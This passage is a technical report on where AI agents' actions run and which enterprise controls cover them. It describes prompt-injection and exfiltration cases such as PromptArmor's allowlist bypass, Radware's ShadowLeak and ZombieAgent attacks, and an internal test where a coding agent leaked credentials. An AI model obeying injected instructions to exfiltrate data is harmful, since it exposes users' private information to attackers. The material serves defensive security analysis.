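# Where AI agents' actions run, and which security controls apply there

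## The parts of an agent and the controls an organisation puts around it

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions and other programs carry them out. The actions are ordinary computer operations, such as opening a web page, running a command, editing a file or sending an email. Each one runs on a particular machine, such as the user's laptop or a server belonging to the company that sells the agent. Sometimes the agent reads a stored copy of a web page, so nothing contacts the website itself. One product can work in several of these ways. In a July 2026 passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reposted, OpenAI wrote that the web and mobile versions of its agent ChatGPT Work run in the cloud, while the desktop app can also use files on the computer.

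Most organisations already have firewalls, logs and security software, much of it designed before AI agents existed. These controls sit on particular machines too. Whether they apply to an agent's action depends on the action's execution path, meaning the machine and network where it runs and the route its traffic takes.

### How a request becomes an action

When an employee pastes a link and types "read this web page and summarise it", several parts of the agent handle the request, and they may run on different machines.

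The model is the neural network that produces text, and it usually runs in its provider's data centre. It can only output text, so it cannot open a web page itself. Some of its output names a tool and the tool's inputs in a fixed format. A tool is any program the agent can call. The agent loop is a program that connects the model to the tools. It sends context to the model, receives the model's next action, has that action carried out and returns the result. A task is a cloud session if the loop runs on the vendor's servers, and a local session if the loop runs on the user's device. In a local session, the model itself usually still runs at the provider.

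*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), traces an action through Codex CLI, a coding agent whose loop runs on the programmer's computer. The user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The loop sends that message to OpenAI's servers, along with standing instructions, a list of tools and a note of the current folder. The model replies with a tool call to run the command that prints the README. The loop runs the command on the programmer's computer, appends the output to everything it has sent so far, and sends it all back to the servers. The model may then return another tool call (there can be hundreds in a single turn) or a message to the user, which ends the turn.

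The user in this example never uploaded the README, but Codex sent its text to OpenAI in the second request. A programmer can point Codex at a different model server, but in the usual setup a local session runs the loop on the device and still sends data to OpenAI.

The web page goes through the same loop. The model returns a call to a page-reading tool, the tool fetches the page, and the page's text goes back to the model, which writes the summary. This sequence doesn't determine which machine fetches the page. In Bolin's sample session, the list of tools includes a shell that runs commands on the laptop, a web search that OpenAI runs on its own servers, and a weather forecast from an MCP server. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. The web search is a provider-side tool, meaning it runs at the provider wherever the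 loop runs. Codex puts only its own shell in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach. Tools from MCP servers need their own safeguards. So a programmer who cuts off the sandbox's network access restricts the shell but not the web search or the weather forecast.

Browsers are a separate case because they store cookies. When someone signs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each later request so the site can recognise the account. Some agents use a fresh browser on the vendor's servers, while others control the browser the user already has open. *Inside Claude Cowork*, by the security firm Pluto Security, describes a desktop agent that controls Chrome directly.

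Files and credentials (passwords, access keys and the tokens that stand in for them) can be stored in yet other places. Files may be on the laptop or in a company file store that the agent reaches through a connector, a link that lets it read from or act in another service. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, describes a desktop design in which credentials stay in the laptop's keychain while the agent's code runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Code inside the virtual machine cannot leak those credentials because they never enter it.

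### The usual controls and where they sit

A perimeter firewall sits where an organisation's network meets the internet, and passes or drops traffic according to rules about addresses, protocols and sometimes content. A web proxy often works alongside it. The laptop connects to the proxy, and the proxy opens a separate connection to the website. Radack (2009) explains in *Protecting Information Systems with Firewalls* that outside computers therefore deal only with the proxy and cannot see the laptop's internal address. A proxy can log or refuse each request by destination. To read encrypted pages, it must decrypt them, which normally requires the organisation to install its own certificate on its devices.

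Name-lookup filtering acts earlier, when the Domain Name System (DNS) translates a site's name into the numerical address a computer needs to connect to it. A DNS filter typically replies that a forbidden name does not exist, so the connection never begins. The *Secure Domain Name System (DNS) Deployment Guide* (Rose, Liu and Gibson, 2026), the current guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends such filtering wherever it is feasible, partly because it protects every kind of device that uses the organisation's DNS service. It does not protect a machine that uses another DNS service. Logs of the lookups are also useful, though they contain only the names of sites and not the pages within them.

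Two more controls operate on the device. Endpoint security, often called EDR (endpoint detection and response), is software that monitors a computer's processes, files and connections. It can also cut an infected machine off from the network, which is the use Legal Services Corporation's *Needed capacities or functions* emphasises. Device management, or MDM, lets administrators enforce settings centrally on all the organisation's machines. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, as of June 2026, describes one such setting, which turns off MCP servers that run on the laptop. Device management has no effect when an employee opens a vendor's website on a home computer.

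Both the services that hold the data and the agent product itself enforce sign-in and role permissions. Sign-in establishes who is asking, and a role, such as "finance staff", carries a fixed set of permissions. These checks are unusually useful with agents because they work wherever the request comes from. Their weakness is that they rely on identity, and Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* that they take little account of why someone wants the data or where it will go next. An agent that signs in as an employee can usually open whatever the employee can.

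Data-loss prevention (DLP) software detects and prevents unauthorised use and transmission of sensitive data, according to the NIST definition adopted in Washington University in St. Louis' *Data Loss Prevention (DLP)*. It searches for things like card numbers or documents marked confidential. It can run on the device, at the proxy or inside a service such as email, and it needs to read the data unencrypted.

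Audit logs record who did what and when. They don't prevent any action, but an investigation may depend on them. The system that handles an action writes the log entry, so for an action on a vendor's servers the organisation has only the records the vendor chooses to make and share.

### A control applies only where the action passes it

A control applies to an action only if the action passes the point where the control sits. Computer security has had a version of this rule since 1972, when a report for the US Air Force introduced the reference monitor, an idealised mechanism that checks every attempt to use a resource. *The Reference Monitor Concept as a Unifying Principle in Computer Security Education* (Irvine, 1999) lists three requirements. The system must invoke the mechanism on every access, since otherwise a program could bypass it. Nobody must be able to tamper with it, and it must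 be small enough to analyse and test completely. The central argument for Ethane, a 2007 design for centrally controlled networks, was that network policies work only if all traffic passes the enforcement point. Tran and colleagues apply this argument to agents and propose a checking program beside each agent, through which every outside request must go.

That proposal suits an organisation that runs its own agents. A customer who buys a finished product cannot put a checkpoint inside the vendor's data centre, and has to work out which existing checkpoints an action will pass through. Even with Tran and colleagues' design, an enterprise cannot see what an external service does with data sent to it.

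A control can also fail to stop harmful actions that pass through it. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the security firm PromptArmor got files out of Anthropic's Cowork despite an egress allowlist, a list of the only destinations that outbound traffic may reach. Anthropic's API was on the list, and the agent uploaded the files there using an attacker's API key, which put them in the attacker's account. The allowlist let the upload through because it checked the destination but not whose account would receive the files.

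Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, describes how an agent can leak data through two actions that policy allows separately. If the agent may read a confidential file and may also send email, a check that considers each action alone will let it email the file's contents. Log-analysis systems can miss the leak too, because their record may show only a call to some service, not what the agent had read beforehand.

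### One request by four paths

In the earlier example of the employee with the link, the laptop is in the office and sends its web traffic through the company's proxy. The proxy and the company's DNS filter both block the linked site. The agent could get the page in four common ways.

| Path | What opens the connection to the site | Network address the site receives | Cookies the site receives | Company controls that the page request passes |
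|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's cloud browser | A browser on the vendor's servers | The vendor's, or that of its hosting company | Those in the cloud browser; the user's account only if the user has signed in there | None on the company's network or device; only the settings and logs that the vendor offers |
| Fetch from the laptop | The agent loop or another program on the laptop | The company proxy's | Normally none, since the program does not share the browser's cookies | DNS filter, proxy, firewall, endpoint security, device management |
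| User's signed-in browser | The browser on the laptop | The company proxy's | The user's own | The same as for a laptop fetch, plus browser policies and the user's permissions at the site |
| Cached index | Nothing at the time of the request; a crawler copied the page earlier | None now; the crawler's at the time of copying | None of the user's | None on the company's network or device; only the settings and logs that the provider offers |

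The company's filter blocks the laptop fetch and the signed-in browser. The cloud browser still opens the page, and the cached index supplies a summary if it holds a copy, because the request for the page doesn't pass through the filter in either case.

On all four paths, the laptop still exchanges the conversation with the vendor over the company's network. A proxy that decrypts this traffic could read the employee's request, including the link, and DLP software could search it. The company could also block the vendor's service entirely. But it cannot use its firewall to allow the cloud browser while blocking that browser from one website, because the connection to the website starts in the vendor's data centre.

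The paths also differ in what they can reach. If the link leads to a page on the company's internal network, the laptop can probably fetch it, but an outside cloud browser can't unless someone has set up a route. The employee's signed-in browser can open a page behind a personal login. That visit comes from the employee's account and the company's network address, much as if the employee had clicked the link.

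The laptop rows in the table describe the best case for the administrator. When the same laptop is used at home without a private link to the office, its traffic goes through a household router and bypasses the perimeter firewall. Endpoint software can also miss some activity. According to the June 2026 version of Anthropic's architecture page, Cowork makes web fetches directly on the device but runs shell commands in a virtual machine that host-based security tools cannot inspect. If the loop and a shell command each downloaded the same page, they would therefore leave different traces on the laptop. Such arrangements also change quickly. Cowork has by default run its code on Anthropic's infrastructure since July, according to Harmonic Security's guide *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), updated in September.

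### When the page contains instructions

The page's author may have hidden a line in it that tells any AI reader to look up the user's private data and email it to a certain address. In this attack, called prompt injection, an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives nearly the same example. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Agents are vulnerable because the model receives the user's request and the page's contents as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text it works on, and cannot reliably tell which words carry the user's authority.

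Training has made the attack harder. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 in one standard test succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5 to 6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. The higher figure is more relevant to web pages, since an attacker can keep rewriting a page and wait for more agents to read it. Training a model to distrust web pages also helps less when the bad instruction comes from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into pasting a prompt that, among routine setup steps, told the company's coding agent to read a file of cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside server. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outbound traffic would have stopped the attack.

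Exfiltration is moving private data to someone not entitled to it. A single web request can be enough, because the request itself can carry data. If an agent requests an image from an attacker's server and the image's address contains a customer's name and account number, the server receives both with the request, whether or not the image exists. Willison adds that a link also works if the agent can get the user to click it. A tool that an administrator considers "read only" may therefore be able to send data out.

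Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can place instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent send private data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, though an injected instruction could still do other damage, such as deleting files or corrupting an answer. A single tool can also combine all three. Willison's example is an MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub, which could read public comments that anyone might have written, access private code, and publish changes where an attacker could see them.

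An agent that reads neither outside content nor private data is not very useful as an assistant. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, argues that the third element, the agent's ability to send data out, is by far the easiest to restrict without spoiling the product. He was writing about Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that OpenAI released in June 2026 to limit outbound requests. OpenAI's description warns that an injection can still arrive in cached web content or an uploaded file.

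The four paths expose different things to the same malicious page. In the laptop fetch, the private data may be the files on the machine, and a stolen file has to get past the company's DNS filter and proxy. A cloud browser may have little private data at first, but once the user adds a connector to the company's file store, a document can go from the store to the vendor to the attacker without touching the company's network. The signed-in browser gives the agent access to every account the user has open, and the agent can send data out through the user's own webmail, which the company presumably allows. With the cached index, looking up the page sends nothing to the attacker's site, but the copy still contains the hidden line, and any other tool in the session that can make a web request may send the data out.

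## Agents that run on the vendor's servers

In a cloud session, the vendor runs the agent loop and the computer that executes the agent's code, and often a web browser too. The user's laptop or phone mostly displays the conversation. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026) lists the selling points of this design: files stay off the laptop, Microsoft enforces security centrally, and a task keeps running when the laptop is off. The design also puts most of the agent's actions beyond the reach of the customer's firewall and endpoint software.

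### A Claude Cowork task from request to deletion

Suppose an employee asks Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, to compare three suppliers' price lists and write a recommendation. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, as of late 2026, Anthropic's servers create a sandbox for that session alone and run the agent loop inside it. Any code Claude writes for the task, such as a script that lines up the prices, runs there too. Sandboxes share no data with one another, even within one company, and Anthropic keeps them separate from its corporate systems and the machines it uses to train models.

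The sandbox cannot reach private network addresses, which work only inside an organisation or household. If one of the price lists is on the company's intranet, the request for it fails. An administrator controls access to the public internet through a setting. Enterprise organisations start with no network access, and if the administrator permits some destinations, a proxy outside the sandbox blocks all others.

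The other price lists are in the company's online file store, which the employee has linked through a connector. Anthropic's servers call the file store from outside the sandbox, so the token that authorises the connector never enters the sandbox. The sandbox holds only tokens for the current session, which expire within hours. But an attacker may not need the connector's token. If a price list contains a hidden instruction to fetch other documents, the agent can use the connector to fetch any that the employee is allowed to open. An administrator can reduce this risk by requiring a fresh approval for every tool call that needs permission.

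When the session ends, Anthropic destroys the sandbox, along with any temporary files, installed programs and leftover tokens. The conversation and the finished recommendation stay in the employee's Claude account. The commercial terms that cover the organisation's other data also apply to them, and prohibit using any of it for training. Although Cowork's environment is temporary, a records manager still needs to find out how long the account keeps its contents.

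### ChatGPT Work's computer and its separate browser

OpenAI released ChatGPT Work on July 9, 2026. About three weeks later, Shlok (2026) reconstructed its design from outside in *Unpacking ChatGPT Work*, mostly by exploring the product with OpenAI's Codex. He observed first-hand what the agent could see and do, but his account of the services behind it is partly inference, and OpenAI may have changed those services since.

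Shlok found that the agent's code runs in a microVM, a small virtual machine that isolates one customer's work from another's. On the Pro plan, the microVM had eight processors, 20 GB of memory and a 64 GB disk. The browser runs on a different computer, in a Chrome service that OpenAI hosts. The agent controls it through tool calls that click, type, scroll, take screenshots or move files between the browser and the microVM.

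An agent's code and its web tools can have different network access because they are separate. Willison (2026), in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, found a similar difference in an earlier ChatGPT product in January 2026. Code in the container could not make general requests to the internet, but a separate download tool could fetch some public addresses. An agent may therefore be able to open a website even if its code has no internet access.

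ChatGPT Work also keeps more of its working state than Cowork's cloud sessions do. According to Shlok, OpenAI copies the agent's workspace to lasting storage and restores it onto a fresh virtual machine when needed, so when the user returns to a task, the agent still has its earlier scripts, databases and half-finished documents. *From fork() to Fleet* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a talk by an OpenAI infrastructure engineer, describes the same general design, with a safe place to run code, durable storage, and a scheduler that restores the work wherever there is capacity.

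Deleting a file from such a system may take more than one step. An uploaded file exists both as a working copy in the task's folder and as an item in the user's ChatGPT Library, and Shlok found that the two do not synchronise. When another task changed the Library version, the original task went on reading the old copy. He also found no stated retention period for the task folders. Removing a confidential document from the Library may therefore leave the working copy in place.

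An organisation can decide whether its members may run agents on the vendor's servers. In ChatGPT Enterprise, administrators can grant permission for Work Cloud and Work Local separately, and a member with only the local permission cannot start a cloud task.

### Microsoft's and Google's versions

Microsoft describes a similar design for Researcher with Computer Use, part of Microsoft 365 Copilot, in *Introducing Researcher with Computer Use in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (gauravanand, 2025). In this design, the agent loop runs in a Microsoft service that sends commands to a temporary virtual machine on Windows 365, Microsoft's service for renting Windows computers in the cloud. The machine has a browser and a command line, but no connection to the user's device or company intranet. Microsoft assigns it to one conversation and keeps neither its intermediate files nor any user credentials afterwards.

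Researcher also switches off access to the organisation's data by default when a user turns on computer use. This withholds most of the private data, one element of Willison's lethal trifecta, while the agent is exposed to another, untrusted web pages. The user can switch chosen sources back on unless an administrator has forbidden combining the organisation's data with computer use.

A customer can still manage a machine in the vendor's data centre. Microsoft's *Windows 365 for Agents* (2026) describes cloud PCs that run in Microsoft's own subscription, while the device-management service Intune manages them and the sign-in service Entra ID restricts access by location and risk. Copilot Cowork, which Microsoft released in June 2026, also runs in the cloud, but it carries out browser tasks in Edge on the user's device, where the customer's existing sign-in, data-loss and browsing rules apply.

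Google's help pages describe how its remote browsers behave but give little detail about the machines that run them. Gemini Agent, an experimental feature for personal accounts in the United States, works in a remote browser that the user can take over. Gemini Spark, Google's agent for everyday tasks, also began with a remote browser, and 9to5Google's *Gemini Spark can now use Chrome to auto browse* reported the addition of desktop Chrome in July 2026. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* warns that Spark may move to the remote browser if the user's device becomes unavailable.

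Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* warns that if the user asks Gemini Agent to work in Gmail through the remote browser, it may do so even when the user has disconnected the Gmail app from Gemini. The warning applies to any product that offers both connectors and a browser, because removing a connector doesn't block access through the website.

### Signing in from a cloud browser

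A cloud browser starts without the user's cookies, so it can load only what a signed-out visitor could until someone signs in. OpenAI added a sign-in form to ChatGPT Work's browser in August 2026, and its *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains the steps. The agent pauses when it reaches a sign-in page. A second model checks the page for signs of phishing, and the user can inspect the website's address. The user then enters a username, a password and, if the site asks for one, a two-factor code into a form on their own device. The form sends these directly to the remote browser. The model that controls the agent does not see the username or password, and OpenAI does not store them.

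The website replies with a cookie, as it would to any browser, and the cloud browser keeps it. Later tasks can then use the account until the session expires or the user clears it. In *Unpacking ChatGPT Work*, Shlok describes signing in to Google during one task and finding a new task already signed in. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reported that a sign-in on an iPhone also worked when the reviewer moved to a Mac. Both devices were controlling the same remote browser.

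An agent cannot be tricked into repeating a password it has never seen, but hiding the password does not limit what the agent can do once it is signed in. With the cookie, the agent can read the account's pages and press its buttons, and an attacker could try to exploit that access through a hidden instruction. OpenAI's safeguards at this stage are permission prompts for new websites and a confirmation request before consequential actions such as payments.

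The lasting session also changes what a user has to do to cut off access. Shutting down or wiping the laptop leaves the cookie on OpenAI's servers, and signing out of the website in the laptop's browser usually ends only that browser's session. To sign the remote browser out, the user can clear the site's data in ChatGPT's cloud browser settings or use the website's option to end all sessions, if it has one. Google offers a similar control for clearing site data in Gemini Agent, but it deletes the saved data for every site at once.

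ChatGPT also has an Active sessions page, which lists the devices signed in to OpenAI's products and can log them out. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes*, the page does not cover third-party app sessions or connected apps, though that entry predates cloud sign-in. A user who logs out there should also clear the cloud browser's data. When an employee leaves, closing their ChatGPT account should stop them from starting new tasks, but the company also needs to end their sessions at the websites, especially those that do not use the company's central sign-in.

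Many companies use conditional access, which means their sign-in service admits a user only under set conditions, such as using a company-managed laptop or connecting from an office network address. A cloud browser normally meets neither condition, even when the person typing the password is in the office at a managed laptop. A reader who commented on Microsoft's Researcher announcement described this problem. The reader wanted the agent to check some dashboards, but the task required a company sign-in and the company's policy refused external devices, even though Microsoft owned both the virtual machine and the sign-in service.

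An administrator might respond by adding the vendor's addresses to the approved list. OpenAI publishes address ranges for some of its products, but cautions that they identify a network it operates, not a particular user or workspace. A rule that admits such a range also admits requests that OpenAI's other customers send from it, so the administrator must rely on the password and second factor to keep those customers out. A two-factor code doesn't show where the browser is running, because the user can type it into OpenAI's form from anywhere.

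Some vendors instead let customers restrict access to the vendor's own product. Anthropic lets an organisation require an enrolled device and a recent sign-in before anyone uses a Cowork cloud session, and OpenAI lets Enterprise customers restrict the IP addresses from which people reach their workspace. These rules control who can direct the agent and from where, but the websites the agent visits still receive its requests from the vendor's data centre.

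### Websites that refuse a cloud browser

Some websites block a cloud browser but allow the same task from the user's own computer. When Shlok asked ChatGPT Work to use Amazon's US site, Amazon rejected the cloud browser as an unsupported "session or client". Google Photos repeatedly timed out when he asked the agent to copy a shared album. Both tasks worked in local mode. He attributes the difference to the cloud browser's location in a data centre. That probably explains Amazon's refusal, but the Google Photos timeouts could have other causes.

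Websites have reason to suspect traffic from data centres, because programs that copy content in bulk or test stolen passwords also tend to run there. OpenAI acknowledges that a site may block its cloud browser but work normally in the user's own browser, and it leaves that decision to the site. It signs the cloud browser's requests so that sites can recognise them if they choose to. Shlok found that the agent attempts CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from programs) only with the user's permission, and that it is instructed not to disguise the browser.

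Sign-ins can fail because a site blocks the agent or because something malfunctions. The MacStories reviewer found that some sites' security measures prevented a login, but also encountered a frozen interface and login panels that never appeared. On Apple's affiliate dashboard, the reviewer had to take over and solve several CAPTCHAs before the agent could continue.

A website's refusal to serve a cloud browser matters to the company mainly because the user's next step can change which controls apply, without anyone making a decision about security. OpenAI advises users to try another website or open the page in their own browser. If the user instead repeats the task in local mode, the agent gets the page from the laptop, and the company's proxy and endpoint software apply again. The agent may also gain access to the laptop's files. A company can also block cloud browsers from any website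 it runs for staff or customers.

### What the company gains and what it no longer sees

The main benefit of running an agent on the vendor's servers is that a mistake or an attack starts where there is little to damage. If the agent downloads a malicious program and runs it in a Cowork cloud sandbox, the program can reach the material in that session and whatever the network setting allows. It cannot scan the office network. It also cannot reach files on the employee's laptop to encrypt them, unless the employee has connected their folder through the desktop app.

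Connectors and sign-ins reduce this advantage, because the company's most sensitive material is often in email and online file storage, which the agent can then read without access to the office network.

When an agent runs on the vendor's servers, the company can no longer observe its work directly. Anthropic tells administrators that endpoint security tools cannot observe cloud sessions, because these run entirely outside the company's devices, and advises them to account for this before rolling out Cowork. The company's proxy still handles traffic between the laptop and the vendor, but not the agent's separate connections to websites and file stores.

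The customer is left with the record that the vendor supplies. Anthropic provides records of Cowork activity through its Compliance API, which a customer's own systems can use to collect them. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) lists the events that OpenAI exported as of April 2026 for workspace agents, a related product in which teams share cloud agents. These events include the start and end of each run, the agent's messages, calls to connectors, and changes to the agent's memory. OpenAI aimed to include 99% of events in the log within 30 minutes, which is fast enough for an investigation but too slow to stop a web request that takes a second. The list does not include individual web pages, though OpenAI separately offers fuller traces of each run.

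A company that already uses the vendor's security products may lose less visibility into an agent's work. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft announces general availability of Copilot Cowork* (2026) reports that Copilot Cowork's prompts, responses and documents pass through existing Microsoft 365 controls, including audit logs and tools for legal searches and insider risk. The company can examine the agent's work in the same place it examines employees' email.

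The vendor's records can also be sensitive. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI has since replaced with ChatGPT Work, took screenshots of its browser to read pages. OpenAI kept the screenshots in the conversation until the user deleted it, and a limited number of its staff and contractors could view them. Google warns that sharing a Gemini Agent chat by public link also shares the screenshots from the remote browser. If the agent was working in a payroll system, anyone with the link may be able to see the payroll pages.

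### ShadowLeak, a theft that never touched the company's network

In 2025 the security firm Radware demonstrated a possible consequence of the loss of visibility. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that reads sources for five to thirty minutes and then writes a report. In the demonstration, the user had connected Gmail to Deep Research and allowed it to search the web. The mailbox contained a genuine message from the personnel department with an employee's name and address. The attacker sent the user an ordinary-looking email with instructions hidden in its formatting, for example as white text on a white background.

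When the user asked Deep Research to study the day's emails, the agent read both messages, took the name and address from the genuine one, and followed the hidden instructions in the other. It encoded these personal details in a URL on the attacker's server and opened that URL. Radware calls the attack "zero-click" because the user did not have to open the malicious email or click a link, though the user did have to start a research task.

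The connector carried the emails from Google's servers to OpenAI's, and OpenAI's servers then sent the data to the attacker. None of this traffic crossed the company's network or the user's laptop, so the web proxy had no request to block, the endpoint software had no process to watch, and the browser had no page to display. The user saw no sign of the leak. The only place the company might have intervened was the incoming email. Radware suggests removing invisible text before an agent reads a message, but considers this a weak defence on its own.

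The agent recognised early versions of the email as malicious and refused to follow them, and later versions worked only some of the time. Radware's researchers eventually produced one that succeeded in every repeated test, though they do not say how many tests they ran. Radware sells protection against such attacks and used its own test data, so the result shows that the theft was possible but is little evidence of how often anyone attempted it.

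Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI through the reporting service Bugcrowd on June 18, 2025, and sent a more reliable version of the attack the next day. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged the flaw and marked it resolved on September 3. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* reported that Radware had confirmed the fix but believed that many similar weaknesses remained undiscovered.

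EchoLeak, which Aim Security demonstrated earlier against Microsoft 365 Copilot, also used instructions hidden in an email, but the data left by another route. According to Radware, this kind of attack puts the data in the address of an image in the assistant's answer, and the user's client (the browser or app that displays the answer) sends the data out when it requests the image. On an office laptop, this request passes through the company's DNS filter and proxy, which could block or record it. Vendors can also limit the sites from which their clients load images. Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses that Deep Research could open from OpenAI's servers.

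OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak by stopping ChatGPT from altering web addresses, so that it could no longer add stolen data to them. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a way around this fix, in which the attacker supplies many complete addresses and the agent encodes the data by which ones it opens and in what order. As with ShadowLeak, the requests came from OpenAI's servers. Radware also tried a version that leaked data through images in the user's browser and found it less reliable and easier to block, which supports the distinction between the two routes. In another variant, a malicious file planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory, so the leak continued in later conversations.

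Radware reported ZombieAgent on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on December 16. According to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, OpenAI restricted the agent from opening links from emails, with some exceptions. Between those dates, customers could disconnect the mailbox or stop using the feature, but they could not repair the flaw or filter the outgoing requests. Radware recommends continuous monitoring that compares an agent's actions with what the user asked for. For an agent on the vendor's servers, this monitoring needs either the vendor's cooperation or a place inside the vendor's system, because the requests never pass through the customer's equipment.

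## Agents that run on the user's device

A local session starts on the user's computer, within reach of the company's usual controls. The user's files are on the same computer, and in some designs the agent also starts inside accounts the user is already signed in to. Local agents differ mainly in how much of the machine they can access. Claude Code, Codex and the desktop version of ChatGPT Work act on the machine directly. Cowork's local sessions confine code to a virtual machine. Browser agents work on web pages in the user's own browser.

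### Claude Code, Codex and ChatGPT Work

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs as an ordinary program under the user's account. Without further limits, its shell commands can open any file the user can open and connect to any machine the computer can reach. They can also use credentials stored in the user's files, such as access keys for a cloud service. Any server they connect to receives the network address of the user's computer or the company's proxy.

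At first, Claude Code could read freely but needed the user's approval to write files, run commands or use the network. Anthropic found that users accepted about 93% of the approval prompts, and paid less attention to each as they saw more of them. It then added a sandbox that the operating system enforces. Most commands inside the sandbox run without a prompt, which cut prompts by 84%.

As of October 2026, Claude Code's sandbox is off until a user or administrator turns it on, according to Anthropic. It works on macOS, Linux and WSL2 (a Linux environment inside Windows), but not directly on Windows. If a missing component stops it from starting, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox.

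Even when Claude Code's sandbox is on, it covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Claude's tools for reading and editing files and fetching web pages run outside it, under separate permission rules. Local MCP servers and hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points) also run outside it, with the user's full access. Listing the sandbox's permitted domains therefore doesn't limit which pages the web tool can fetch. To put everything behind one boundary, a programmer has to run Claude Code itself inside a container or virtual machine.

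A local agent can also run an attacker's code before the user asks it to do anything. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that allowed this. In the simplest case, a programmer downloaded a project to review it, and the project's settings file contained a hook, which is a command that Claude Code runs automatically. Claude Code read the file as it started and ran the hook before asking whether the programmer trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed the flaws by delaying this step until the user agrees.

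Codex has stricter defaults. As of June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its sandbox is on by default, and commands have no network access and can write only to the project's folder and temporary locations. If the user turns on network access, commands can connect anywhere unless the user also enables an optional network proxy. The proxy restricts commands to chosen destinations and blocks private addresses, including those reached through public-looking names. Codex also has a sandbox for ordinary Windows.

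Whether an agent should be allowed to connect to services on the user's computer depends on the work. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's own configuration, which blocks some destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, but lets Codex connect to services on the same computer. Programmers often need this to test a website they are building. A company that runs a sensitive database on its programmers' machines might restrict these connections.

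ChatGPT Work's local mode is for office tasks. With the user's permission, it can use local files and desktop apps, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*. A desktop email program is usually already signed in, so an agent that controls it may not need a password. Administrators control local Work and local Codex with separate permissions, so turning off one leaves the other available.

### A web fetch from the user's own address

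An undated technical article, *Inspecting Claude Code's Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying*, tested where Claude Code's web requests start. Its author ran the agent in a separate network environment on a Linux computer, passed its traffic through a decrypting proxy, and prompted it to fetch example.com and then run a web search. The captured traffic included a request sent directly from the computer to example.com, which returned the full page. Prompts and tool calls went to Anthropic in other requests.

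The request therefore came from the user's computer, not Anthropic's servers, and example.com received the user's network address. The computer's firewall rules and VPN routing apply to such a request. But the agent can also try any internal address the computer can reach, such as a company wiki, a router's settings page or a test server on the same machine. If Claude Code runs on a rented cloud machine, it may reach the metadata address, where programs on that machine can often obtain the machine's credentials.

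A cloud browser outside the network normally can't open these internal pages. But when Claude Code fetches one, the agent loop sends its text to the model, so the contents can reach Anthropic even though Anthropic's servers couldn't have opened the page directly. The request for the page usually doesn't pass through a perimeter firewall, because traffic between two machines in the same office doesn't cross the edge of the network.

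The web tool does not normally have the browser's cookies, so it should not be able to read internal pages that require a sign-in. Pages open to anyone on the office network are the most exposed. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025) found that the tool upgraded plain "http" addresses to encrypted "https" ones, which may fail on an old internal site that has no encryption. An unsandboxed shell command can still request the same page over http, so the upgrade does not reliably protect it.

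Before it retrieves a page, the fetch tool also sends the site's hostname to Anthropic to check it against a blocklist, according to *Data usage*, Anthropic's 2026 page about Claude Code. It doesn't send the rest of the address or the page. An internal hostname can still reveal an unannounced product or acquisition if it contains the name. Customers can turn the check off, and newer versions of the government edition of Claude's desktop app no longer send the hostname in coding sessions.

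Other tools block internal addresses by default. Docker, which makes software for running programs in containers, documents an agent fetch tool that blocks private addresses and the metadata address unless the user permits them. According to Anthropic, as of December 2026 Claude Code blocks WebSockets (connections that stay open so a server can keep sending messages) to private addresses, but behind a proxy it doesn't check the address that the proxy finds. The traffic-inspection article shows how firewall rules around the agent can drop requests to private addresses, but for production use it recommends allowing only the destinations the agent needs.

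### Cowork's split between the laptop and a virtual machine

Cowork is for people who may not be able to judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic relied less on having them approve commands. Cowork's local sessions run code in a virtual machine on the user's device. As of late 2026, only existing desktop deployments have local sessions. On the Pro and Max plans, Anthropic limits local sessions to tasks started on the device before October 6, 2026.

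Suppose an employee connects a folder of invoices and asks Cowork, in a local session, to check them against a supplier's published prices. The steps run in different places:

1. The agent loop, which is part of the Claude desktop app, sends the request from the laptop to the model.
2. The model asks to read an invoice. The loop checks that the file is in a connected folder, reads it directly from the laptop's disk and sends its text to the model.
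3. The model asks for the supplier's web page. The loop fetches it from the laptop, so the supplier receives the laptop's or company proxy's address.
4. The model writes a script to compare the prices. The loop passes the script to a Linux virtual machine on the laptop, where it can open the connected folder but not the rest of the user's files.
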